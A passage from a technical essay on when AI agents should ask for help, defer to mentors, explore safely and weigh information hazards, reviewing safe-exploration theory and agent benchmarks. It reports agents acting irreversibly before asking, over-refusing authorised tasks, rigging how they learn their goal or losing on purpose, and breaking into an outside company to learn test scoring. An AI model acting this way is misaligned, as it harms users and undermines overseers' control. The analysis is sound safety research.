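The owner of the files may already know what the storage agent can't find out by testing its archive. Unlike experimenting, asking also lets the agent learn that an action would be disastrous without taking it.

### Learning about bad actions without taking them

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the case for asking with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it can't tell which is which. Hell is a trap, a state from which the agent can't recover, so an agent that experiments and guesses wrong learns the answer too late to use it. No learning method can guarantee a good result if the agent relies only on its own experience. A mentor, which can be a person or a trusted policy,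 can solve the problem with one answer.

Asking is worth less if the answer might be wrong. In the storage example, suppose the owner is wrong with probability *e*, which is the same whether or not anyone uses the files, and the agent acts on the answer. Asking is then worth 8 − 13*e* under model 1 and 3 − 28*e* under model 2, instead of 8 and 3. Under model 2, archiving without asking is better than asking if *e* is above about 3.6%, and doing nothing is better than asking if *e* is above about 10.7%.

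The owner may also be unaware of what the agent has missed. If both rely on an access log that doesn't record the yearly audit, the owner's answer will contain the same error. An agent that treats the answer as independent confirmation becomes more confident without being better informed.

### Deferring when the worst case looks poor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that combines the worst-case rule with a mentor. The agent has a list of world models, which predict the observations and rewards that follow from its actions, and a list of models of how the mentor behaves. It gives each a probability and updates these by Bayes' rule. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and so does the value of a policy, which is a weighted average of future rewards that counts earlier ones more. At each step, the agent does the following:

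1. It takes the most probable world models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a fixed share *β*, such as 0.95. These are its model set.
2. It finds the policy whose lowest value across the set is highest. Call that value *Y*.
3. It draws one world model and one mentor model at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates *X*, the value of following that mentor in that world.
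4. It draws a random positive number *Z*. If *X* > *Y* + *Z*, or if *Y* = 0, the mentor chooses the next action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy from step 2.

The agent uses probabilities to decide which models belong in the set, then ignores those probabilities when it chooses a policy. It defers when the mentor might do much better than the agent's worst case, so disagreement between the models doesn't trigger a request by itself.

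Suppose three world models have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. A policy of deleting old files is worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 under them, and a policy of leaving files alone is worth 0.5 under all three. Let the mentor's sampled value *X* be 0.8, and let *Z* be uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, which is Cohen and Hutter's example of a suitable distribution.

| Share *β* | Models in the set | Lowest value of deleting | Lowest value of leaving alone | Agent's policy | Chance of deferring |
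|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Delete | 0% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Delete | 10% |
| 0.97 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Leave alone | 15% |

Raising *β* can only add models to the set, so *Y* falls or stays the same. The agent becomes more cautious and, at any moment, at least as likely to defer. Cohen and Hutter don't prove that a higher *β* leads to more requests over the agent's lifetime, since agents with different values of *β* will have different experiences.

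They do prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's, and that the chance of deferring falls to 0. Their safety result concerns any event *E* that hasn't happened before, such as the loss of a company's only backup. The probability that the agent is never the first to cause *E* is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

where *w*(*μ*) is the initial probability of the true world model *μ*. To define *c*_E, imagine a twin of the true model that makes the same predictions until *E* happens and then predicts zero reward forever. *c*_E is the twin's initial probability divided by *w*(*μ*).

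Until *E* happens, no evidence can favour the true model over its twin. If *β* is high enough, the twin therefore stays in the model set, and any policy that would cause *E* at once has a lowest value of 0. The agent picks another policy if one has a lowest value above 0, and otherwise defers.

This protects against disasters that nobody knows how to describe in advance. But the argument applies equally to good events, so the agent is also reluctant to be the first to cause one. The required *β* can also be very high. If *w*(*μ*) is 0.01 and *c*_E is 0.001, a 99% guarantee needs a *β* of at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time before the agent takes over, which could greatly increase the probability of the true model.

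The results assume that the true world is among the world models, that the mentor's actual policy is among the mentor models, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive level. The safety result also requires world models complex enough to detect whether *E* has happened. None of the results establishes how long the agent takes to match the mentor, and nobody could compute its decisions unless the models were very simple.

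The safety guarantee doesn't cover the mentor's own actions, so the theorem still holds if the mentor causes *E* after the agent defers. This is a serious gap if the mentor shares the agent's blind spot, because the agent may defer in situations that are new to both of them.

Cohen and Hutter note that a mentor who watches an agent and intervenes may not recognise a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never carry it out. In their design, the mentor chooses the action instead of judging the agent's proposal. The storage agent could similarly ask the owner "What would you do with these files?" instead of "May I delete these?"

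The agent doesn't have to copy its mentor forever. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads earns a reward of 1 and tails only 1/2. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent will choose heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever the value of *β*.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Plaut and colleagues object to how earlier work, including Cohen and Hutter's, measures reward. That work compares the agent with the mentor from wherever the agent has ended up. An agent in Hell would pass this test, since the mentor could do no better there. Plaut and colleagues start the agent and the mentor separately from the same place and compare their total rewards. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the agent falls further behind at every later step.

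An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), considers only the chance of catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. At each step the agent either acts or asks a mentor, and each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these chances. Regret is the mentor's overall chance minus the agent's.

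"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" first proves that access to a mentor's help isn't enough in general. If the number of requests grows more slowly than the number of steps, the worst-case regret approaches 1, which means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

Their proof relies on many small risks adding up. Suppose an agent makes a million decisions spread over 10,000 kinds of situation. In each kind, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other has an average chance of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. The agent can't learn anything about one kind from the mentor's answer about another, so if it has asked about very few of them, it will choose the risky action about half the time. After some 500,000 risky choices, its chance of having avoided catastrophe is about *e*^−12.5, or 1 in 270,000.

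The positive result requires that the agent could learn the mentor's policy if mistakes were harmless. The policy must belong to a known class that is simple in the sense of having finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if situations are also sufficiently spread out. Under these conditions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of requests both go to 0 as the number of steps grows.

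Their 2025 paper extends this to total reward. The algorithm works as follows:

1. A default learning method proposes an action, based on what the mentor has done before.
2. The agent looks up the most similar recorded situation in which the mentor chose that action.
3. If the distance to that situation is greater than a threshold *ε*, the agent asks, does what the mentor would do, and records the answer.
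4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. At random steps it asks anyway, to improve the default method.

The algorithm needs similar situations to call for similar actions, an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Let *μ*(*s*, *a*) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*, and let *m*(*s*) be the mentor's action there. The assumption is that for some constant *L* and any two situations *s* and *s*′,

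$$|\mu(s, m(s)) - \mu(s, m(s'))| \le L\,\|s-s'\|.$$

Using the mentor's answer from *s*′ in situation *s* can therefore increase the chance of catastrophe by at most *L* times the distance between the two situations. Since the agent acts alone only within *ε* of a recorded situation, each mistake adds at most *Lε* to that chance. Without this assumption, a tiny difference between two situations could make a safe action disastrous, and the agent could not know when to ask. The result for total reward also requires a similar condition on how actions change the situation.

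If situations have *n* dimensions and the agent runs for *T* steps, the final theorem for the spread-out case gives these bounds:

$$\text{lost reward} = O\!\left(L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d\log T + \tfrac{1}{\sigma}\right)\right)$$

$$\text{requests} = O\!\left(T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d + \tfrac{1}{\sigma} + E[D^n]\right)\right)$$

Here *d* is the VC dimension of the policy class, *σ* measures how spread out the situations are, *D* is the greatest distance between any two situations the agent meets, and *O* means the expected quantity grows no faster than the expression, apart from a constant factor. Lost reward and the number of requests both grow more slowly than *T*, so over a long enough run the agent's average reward comes close to the mentor's or exceeds it, and the agent almost never asks.

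"Long enough" may be very long. If we treat the bounds as estimates and ignore everything but the power of *T*, an agent running for a million steps asks on about 3% of them when *n*, the number of dimensions, is 1, about 53% when it is 10, and about 93% when it is 100. Reducing *ε* makes each mistake less harmful, but halving it can multiply the requests about unfamiliar situations by 2ⁿ. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could improve the bounds.

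The agent must also measure similarity perfectly. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which usually carry similar risks. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, the agent's measure of distance has to treat them as very different. Similarly, the storage agent would need to treat a draft contract and the signed copy as far apart, even if they differ by only one page. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar situations remains a major open problem.

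The theorem compares the agent with the mentor, so it guarantees little if the mentor is bad. A mistake that the agent copies from the mentor adds nothing to the agent's regret, so low regret doesn't rule out mistakes they share. Plaut and colleagues say that a high-stakes system should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, it may be better not to build the system.

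The theory also assumes that the mentor answers before the agent has to act. A driver may need several seconds to take over a car, and the owner of some files may be on holiday. An agent whose mentor is slow to answer needs another default in the meantime, such as waiting or taking an action it can undo.

### Do language-model agents ask when they should?

Language-model agents don't run these algorithms. Unless developers add other controls, the agents decide when to ask, and recent tests show that they often decide badly.

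*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 database and software tasks containing 1,131 gaps, which were places where information was missing, ambiguous or contradictory. The agents could question a simulated person, who replied usefully only if a question targeted one of the gaps. In the table, "gaps missed" is the share of gaps that an agent never resolved by asking, "needless questions" is the share of its questions that targeted no gap, and an agent solves a task if it succeeds within three attempts.

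| Task and model | Gaps missed | Needless questions | Solved with full information | Solved when the agent had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 44.7% | 86.0% | 5.3% |
| Database, GPT-5.4 | 77.3% | 45.7% | 86.0% | 17.3% |
| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 64.4% | 88.7% | 35.3% |
| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.8% | 45.7% | 90.7% | 39.3% |
| Software, GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.5% | 43.5% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
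| Software, GPT-5.4 | 73.0% | 47.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Software, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.8% | 52.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.4% | 73.7% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

Every model missed many gaps and asked many needless questions, so changing only how often they ask wouldn't fix the problem. The fall in tasks solved is probably larger than it would be in ordinary work, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could almost never solve by guessing.

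An agent often can't identify the right question before it starts. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the description of a database task but not the database itself, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. Agents therefore need to keep checking for gaps as they work, and to ask before they do anything irreversible.

Agents sometimes act before they ask. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that were told to cancel a flight and rebook on the next one. Some cancelled first, found no suitable seat, and only then reported the problem, leaving the traveller with no flight. Asking a question at that point may look careful in the transcript, but it is too late to prevent the loss.

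Their benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each task the agent should act, and in the other a single change means it should refuse or ask. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right, and one that chooses at random gets at most 25% of them right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% right, and 13 models got fewer than half. Skill at ordinary tasks was largely unrelated to knowing when to stop, so more capable models won't necessarily ask at better times.

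Newer models still ask too rarely. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, includes information tasks where users leave some requirements unsaid. GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of these cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked across the benchmark, only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said and 23% were unrelated to any requirement.

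The agents did respond to explicit instructions. In tasks that involved taking an action, they asked in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review it first and 16% where the user told them to go ahead. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, found that these agents nearly always phrased their questions well but often didn't recognise when they needed to ask one.

Asking didn't reliably improve results in *PersonaCUABench*. When the same task was run with and without a question, four models did better with the question and five did worse. Part of the reason may be the simulated user, whose answers conflicted with the task 9% of the time. Cases with a conflicting answer averaged 0.14, against 0.29 for the others. The conflicting answers may not have caused the whole difference, but they show that an agent also needs to check the answers it gets.

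### Requiring a pause from outside the model

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, blame part of the problem on how developers train and test agents. Many benchmarks check only the final result. An agent that correctly guesses a missing record number gets full credit, while one that stops to ask may run out of steps and get none.

They tested seven models on 120 hazardous scenarios, where an agent lacked some information or authority it needed, and 24 safe ones, where the user had supplied it. The agents ran without a safety policy, with instructions to pause when necessary, or with a checkpoint, which is separate software that intercepts each action and checks for missing details, unconfirmed facts and explicit approval. For four of the models, the table shows the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent stopped, followed by the share of safe ones it completed.

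| Model | No policy | Instructions | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 79.2% | 83.3% / 4.2% | 90.0% / 91.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% / 91.7% | 63.3% / 83.3% | 87.5% / 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% / 29.2% | 75.8% / 8.3% | 90.0% / 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 45.8% | 81.7% / 62.5% | 90.8% / 91.7% |

Without a policy, Llama went ahead too readily, while Claude Opus 4.6 failed to complete most tasks that the user had authorised. The instructions stopped more of the hazardous actions, but GPT-4o then completed only one of the 24 safe scenarios, down from 19, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. The checkpoint stopped the largest number of hazardous actions with every model.

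The test was small and favoured the checkpoint, because the scenarios contained the same three kinds of gap that it checks for. It may do worse on problems its designers didn't anticipate. Several of the models were also old by the time of the study.

Training can also help. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for resolving gaps without asking needless questions. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on one type of task also improved its results on the other.

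### How many needless questions are worth asking

Trinh and colleagues' main score gives equal weight to the share of gaps an agent resolves and the share of its questions that are useful. That weighting may be reasonable for work that people can correct, but it is a poor guide to irreversible actions. In the storage example, asking before deletion loses 1 and can prevent a loss of 40. Asking a reliable owner is therefore better than deleting at once whenever there is more than a 2.5% chance that somebody uses the files. At that threshold, the agent would be right to ask even though 39 of every 40 questions would turn out to be needless.

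An owner who has approved 39 deletions in a row may approve the fortieth without looking. If the owner approves everything, asking is worth 4 under model 1 and −21 under model 2, in each case 1 less than deleting at once. Waghmare and Sufi's replayed runs suggest that approval requests could be frequent enough for careless approval to matter in practice.

The theory doesn't remove the problem of mentor fatigue. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy never changes, however many requests the agent makes. Cohen and Hutter allow the mentor's behaviour to depend on what has happened before, so their mentor could get worse over time, but then their guarantee would be only that the agent performs as well as the worsened mentor. The benchmarks use simulated people, so they can't measure fatigue either.

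Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend that a request for approval name the exact action and its important details, so the person authorises something specific instead of clicking through a vague warning. For the storage agent, that could mean listing the files, showing when anyone last opened them, and warning that nobody can restore them. This should make mistakes easier to notice, but their simulated scenarios couldn't show whether real people would keep reading such requests.

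## When gathering information is itself harmful

Suppose the old files hold evidence from a confidential investigation into their owner. If the storage agent asks him whether he still needs them, it could alert him to the investigation. In the example so far, asking has been a small interruption with a penalty of 1, but a question or an experiment can do far more damage.

### When a probe is worth its risk

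Let *v* be the expected value of a probe when nothing goes wrong, including the value of acting on the result and measured against doing nothing. If the probe also causes an extra loss *L* with chance *q*, it is worth

$$(1-q)\,v + q\,(v-L) = v - qL,$$

so it beats doing nothing only if *q* is below *v*/*L*. In the storage example, asking is worth 8 under model 1 and 3 under model 2. If alerting the owner would lose 200, asking beats doing nothing under model 1 when the chance of alerting him is below 4%, and under model 2 only when it is below 1.5%.

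| Chance of alerting the owner | Value of asking, model 1 | Value of asking, model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7 | 2 |
| 1% | 6 | 1 |
| 2% | 4 | −1 |
| 5% | −2 | −7 |

At 2%, the models agree on the size and probability of the loss but disagree about the probe, because the owner's answer is worth more under model 1. If the models also differ about *q* or *L*, the unanimity rule requires the probe to pass under each model with that model's own figures.

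A good alternative lowers the acceptable risk. Archiving is worth 7 and 2 under the two models, so asking beats archiving only if *q* is below 0.5%. An agent that compared asking only with doing nothing would still ask if *q* were 1%, even though archiving would be better by 1 under both models.

*q* is the hardest number to estimate. An agent relying on experience would have to ask about 200 questions without an incident to rule out a 1.5% risk with 95% confidence. If the risk were 1.5%, those 200 questions would cause three incidents on average, for a total loss of 600.

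### Exploring into a trap

Many reinforcement learning algorithms explore by favouring whatever they have tried least. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) point out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that the guarantees for these algorithms usually assume an ergodic environment, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. A robot helicopter learning to fly violates this assumption because it can't recover from a crash by itself.

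Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require an exploring agent to be able to get home. Let *π*ₒ be its plan for exploring, *π*ᵣ a plan for returning, *T* the time at which somebody recalls it, and *β* its probability distribution over models. The exploration plan is *δ*-safe if

$$\text{there is a } \pi_r \text{ such that } E_{P\sim\beta}\bigl[\Pr\nolimits_P(\text{home} \mid \pi_o \text{ until } T,\ \text{then } \pi_r)\bigr] \ge \delta .$$

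The agent has to find one return plan that works well enough across the models. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, two models are equally likely, and the way back is by an upper route under one and a lower route under the other. A way back certainly exists, but an agent that sets out won't know which route to take. An agent with a model set therefore needs a probe to be reversible under every model, and it also needs either a way back that works across the models or a safe way to find the right one once it is there.

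Averaging the models can hide a trap completely. Suppose a room has a door that either always opens from the inside or never does, with equal probability. In the averaged model, the door opens on half of all attempts, so somebody who keeps trying is sure to get out, whereas the real chance of getting out is 50%.

Moldovan and Abbeel correct for this by subtracting a penalty that grows with the disagreement between the models. For the door, the penalty is 0.5 per attempt, which reduces the estimated chance of escape from 100% to 0%. That is too pessimistic, but the method never overstates safety. They prove that deciding whether a *δ*-safe plan exists is NP-hard, which means that probably no efficient algorithm can do it in every case, so they accept the pessimism. In their experiments, which included exploring Martian terrain, the method still explored better than standard exploration methods.

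Their guarantee is weaker than unanimity because it averages over models. With *δ* at 0.9, an exploration plan can pass even if a model with 5% probability predicts that the agent will never return. The unanimity rule would reject the plan if, under that model, being stuck were worse than staying at home.

### Agents that try everything

Some agents can't avoid traps indefinitely, because their standard of success requires them to keep exploring. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider asymptotically optimal agents. Such an agent eventually does as well as anyone could from its current position in any computable environment (roughly, one whose probabilities a computer could calculate).

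Cohen and colleagues prove that for such an agent, any event either happens or becomes permanently inaccessible, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent would have to lose a great deal of ability before it could no longer come to harm.

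The proof has two steps:

1. The agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose it stopped trying some course of action. Everything it has seen would also fit an environment in which one more try brings the highest possible reward forever. The agent would fail in that environment, so it wouldn't be asymptotically optimal.
2. If a dangerous course of action destroys the agent with a chance of at least *ε* each time, its chance of surviving *n* attempts is at most (1 − *ε*)ⁿ, which goes to 0. With *ε* at 1 in 1,000, that is about 37% after 1,000 attempts and about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000.

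The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no sequence of actions brings almost the highest possible reward forever, because an agent that found a heaven could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that the result holds for the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time even without this assumption. The theorem also assumes that the agent cannot rule out any computable environment in advance, so an agent that already knew certain actions were pointless or fatal could avoid them.

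An agent that maximises expected value under a single prior may stop exploring without being told to. In an example from the same paper, one action always pays 1/2. A second action has an even chance of never paying. Otherwise, it pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 at every step after that. The agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. At the first step, trying the second action raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and still gets nothing, the probability that it will never pay is about 99%. A further try is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent should stick to the first action.

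The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that follows the unanimity rule either, unless its model set leads it to try everything. If an untried action is fatal under even one model, the rule can block that action forever, and the agent may never learn whether it was harmless or even wonderful. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he could be missing out. Few people would object to that caution, but the same rule could stop an agent from ever trying a useful medicine.

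### Steering and testing with the same action

In the early 1960s, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described this kind of problem as dual control. Each action a controller takes both steers the system and tests how it responds. Strong actions are better for probing because their effects are easier to tell apart from random variation, but caution calls for weaker ones because a strong action does more harm if the controller has misjudged the system.

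Suppose a doctor wants to lower a patient's blood pressure by 10 points with a drug that lowers it by *b* points per unit. The doctor's estimate of *b* has a mean of 1 and a variance of *P*. If harm is the square of the amount by which the treatment misses its target, the expected harm from a dose of *u* units is

$$E\bigl[(10-bu)^2\bigr] = (10-u)^2 + P u^2 .$$

This is lowest at *u* = 10/(1 + *P*). A doctor who is certain that *b* is 1 gives 10 units, and one whose estimate has a variance of 1 is more cautious and gives 5.

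After each dose, the doctor takes a reading whose error has a variance of 25. If the estimate and the error both follow normal distributions, Bayes' rule reduces the variance of the estimate to

$$P' = \frac{25P}{25+u^2P}.$$

| First dose | Expected harm from this dose | Variance before | Variance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 units | 50 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 units | 100 | 1 | 0.2 |

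Suppose the drug wears off before the next dose and the first reading matches the prediction, so the mean stays at 1. The best second dose then has an expected harm of about 33 if the first dose was 5 units, and about 17 if it was 10. The larger first dose does 50 more harm at the start and prevents about 17 at each later dose. If we count only what we learn from the first reading, the larger dose is worthwhile when more than three doses will follow. A doctor who considers only the present dose will always choose 5 units.

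Caution can also slow learning when the doctor most needs to learn. If the variance is 9, the cautious dose is 1 unit, and the reading reduces the variance only to about 6.6.

The unanimity rule can stop learning altogether. Suppose the doctor instead has several models, each certain of its own value of *b*. If these values run from 0.5 to 3, then under every model any dose below about 6.7 units does less harm than no dose. Now add a model under which the drug raises blood pressure. Under this model, even a hundredth of a unit is slightly harmful. The reading also has no value, because the model already implies that the patient should take nothing, so *v* is 0 in the test for probes and any expected loss is enough to reject the probe. The patient therefore never takes the drug, and the doctor never gets the evidence that could remove the mistaken model from the set.

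A doctor could avoid this by accepting a small loss under the most pessimistic model in exchange for a large gain under the others. That relaxes the unanimity rule, and somebody has to decide how large a loss to accept.

### Knowledge that helps someone do harm

An experiment can go as planned and still produce a harmful result. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) uses the term for risks that arise when true information spreads, or could spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it.

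The most obvious case is specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A general idea can also be dangerous if a capable person can work out the details, and so can a demonstration that something is possible. Drawing attention to facts that are already public can make them more dangerous too. An attacker has to search through a huge number of possible plans, and a study of a country's worst vulnerabilities shortens the search. The storage agent would create a similar hazard if it searched the company's systems for unprotected medical records and listed them, because a thief who found the list would know where to look.

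Trying to hide information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom mentions Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Information can also harm the person who has it. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who puts on a blindfold can't reliably swerve at the last moment, and an opponent who sees the blindfold has good reason to give way. Taking off the blindfold would give the driver more information but weaken their position. Good's theorem doesn't apply here, because the opponent reacts to what the driver can see.

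The acceptance test still applies to such probes, but its inputs are harder to estimate because the chance of harm depends on what other people will do with a discovery, perhaps decades later. For example, a country far ahead in military technology might expect new weapons research to make it safer, but if rivals soon copy each new weapon, the research may only make the next war more destructive.

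A probe can also become less valuable while it is under way. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. Bostrom reports that Richard Feynman later thought his decision to join was justified, but that he had failed morally by not reconsidering it once it was clear that Germany could be defeated without the bomb. An agent running a long and dangerous investigation would need to keep checking, as it learns more, whether the investigation is still justified.

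Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as if it didn't exist, because ignorance has dangers of its own and people may already invest too little in gathering information. When the danger comes from partial information, the best response may be to provide more. His paper catalogues possible harms without estimating how common or serious they are, so it can help an agent notice a risk but not assign a value to *q*.

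### Probes that change the answer

Sometimes a probe changes what it measures. If the storage agent opens every file to see what is inside, the access log may record them all as recently opened, making unused files look as if they are in use.

The problem is more serious when the agent has a stake in the result. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn what their goal should be while acting to achieve it. Its main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal that parent names. Becoming a banker gives a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor gives a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can secure the easier goal, banking, by asking the mother.

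Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour can change which goal it should expect to end up with. They call a process uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can't control.

They tested this on a small grid where each step carried a penalty of 0.1. The agent could visit a parent before collecting either money (the banker's reward) or a stethoscope (the doctor's reward). They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared the agent with one whose goal was always whatever the mother would say.

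| What the parents would say | What the agent learns to do | Reward it expects | Reward under the correct goal | Reward of the comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, though her answer is certain, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father because he is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

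In the second case the agent avoids a question because it would have to act on the answer. Until it asks, it gives each goal equal weight, and the money looks attractive. A system that logged only the agent's questions would miss this failure, because the agent never asks.

An agent of this kind can choose an action that is worse under every goal. In a simpler version of the example, Armstrong and colleagues add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother. The child still asks her and gets 9 as a banker, instead of asking the father and getting 1 as a doctor. But asking the father is better by 1 if either goal is held fixed. The unanimity rule would prevent this mistake only if the agent compares the two questions under each goal separately and doesn't let its choice of question decide which goal counts.

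Preventing the agent from shifting the odds isn't enough. Suppose a coin toss determines whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent should try to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. Each colour still has an even chance of being the one the agent wants to win, so the process isn't riggable. But the agent will reverse the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

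Armstrong and colleagues propose to fix this by basing the goal on what the answer would have been without the agent's interference. In their example, the reward is the one somebody would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from doing so about the message that would otherwise have been there.

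This remedy requires designers to decide many things in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for anyone who wants to correct a system later, because the agent could try to influence the channel they would use to correct it.

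The storage agent can run into this problem even with a simple learning process. If it gets credit for freeing space, it has a reason to ask the colleague most likely to approve, or to describe the files as "obsolete" in its question. Either would make the answer less informative but still produce a record of consent.

### Probes the agent has no right to make

The research nonprofit METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded in August that agents that had broken into an outside company during a test seemed to have done so mainly to understand how the test scored them.

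The acceptance test doesn't reliably prevent this kind of probe. If an agent's values cover only its own task, a loss to an outsider doesn't count towards *L*. Even if the agent counts every loss correctly, a positive result shows only that the probe's expected benefit exceeds its expected loss. It doesn't give the agent the right to impose the risk on somebody who hasn't agreed to it. The storage agent shouldn't search the owner's private messages for references to the files, even if it might learn a lot and would be unlikely to be discovered.

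Permission therefore works better as a separate condition than as another term in the sum. The agent first discards the probes it has no authority to make, then applies the test to the rest. This works only if someone has clearly defined the agent's authority. An instruction to "find out whether anyone uses these files" could mean checking the access log or searching everyone's email, and an agent with a strong enough incentive to get the answer may choose the broader reading.

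### Safer ways to find out

An agent can often get some of the information more safely by using a sandbox, an isolated copy of a system in which mistakes don't affect the original. The storage agent could delete the files from a copy of the server and see whether any programs stop working. But this test can't show whether an auditor will ask for the files next spring. Plaut and colleagues object more broadly to relying on laboratory training, where every error is recoverable. They argue that a sufficiently general agent will eventually meet situations its training didn't include, and that models often behave unpredictably in such situations.

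A sandbox also has to be closed off, and the agent has to know whether it is in one, which Mythos 5 misjudged. Isolation doesn't make a dangerous discovery safe either, since anyone who reads the results can take the knowledge outside.

Small trials can also limit the damage. Moldovan and Abbeel describe how novice pilots of remote-controlled helicopters at first stay low enough to land safely just by switching off the engine. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) turns a similar idea into an algorithm and tests it on a rover exploring an unknown map. The rover starts from places known to be safe and works outwards, using its measurements to judge where it can safely go next. This method needs a safe starting point, and it works only if risk changes gradually enough for safe places to be evidence about their neighbours. It could miss a sudden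 hazard, such as a cliff hidden in otherwise flat ground.

Some harms don't shrink with the size of the trial. One message is enough to alert the owner of the files, and one leaked record can't be made secret again. Small trials can also miss rare problems. If one file in 1,000 is important, deleting ten at random to see whether anyone complains will miss it 99% of the time. Repeating the trials lets small risks add up.

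Passive observation avoids interfering with the system. The storage agent can watch the access log without alerting anyone or taking anything offline. However, this shows only what happens under current conditions, just as a doctor can't learn a drug's effects by watching a patient who never takes it. Observation can also take a long time if the files are needed only once a year, and the agent may mistake a backup program that opens every file each night for an employee using them. Watching people's behaviour can also invade their privacy, and the resulting records could be stolen.

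The least intrusive probe is usually to study information the agent already holds and has permission to use, such as retention policies, old support requests or earlier test results. The agent can do this without contacting anyone or changing anything. But if it kept every model that fitted its evidence, rereading that evidence won't help it choose between them. It needs material it hasn't yet considered, or a better analysis of what it has. Even then, Bostrom's point about attention applies, because combining harmless records can reveal something dangerous that none of them reveals alone.

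It usually makes sense to try this first, since the result can change the risk of every later probe. A note in the legal department's records might show that the owner is under investigation, in which case the agent would know not to ask him and could ask the legal department instead. But if the company has sensibly kept those records from the agent, it won't find the note and will underestimate *q* for asking the owner.

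## When one action can satisfy every model

The storage agent's models may still disagree after it has read everything it has permission to read. In that case, it can leave its default only if it finds an action that is better than the default under all of them. If the agent may combine its options, a theorem from game theory gives the exact condition for such an action to exist.

### The minimax condition

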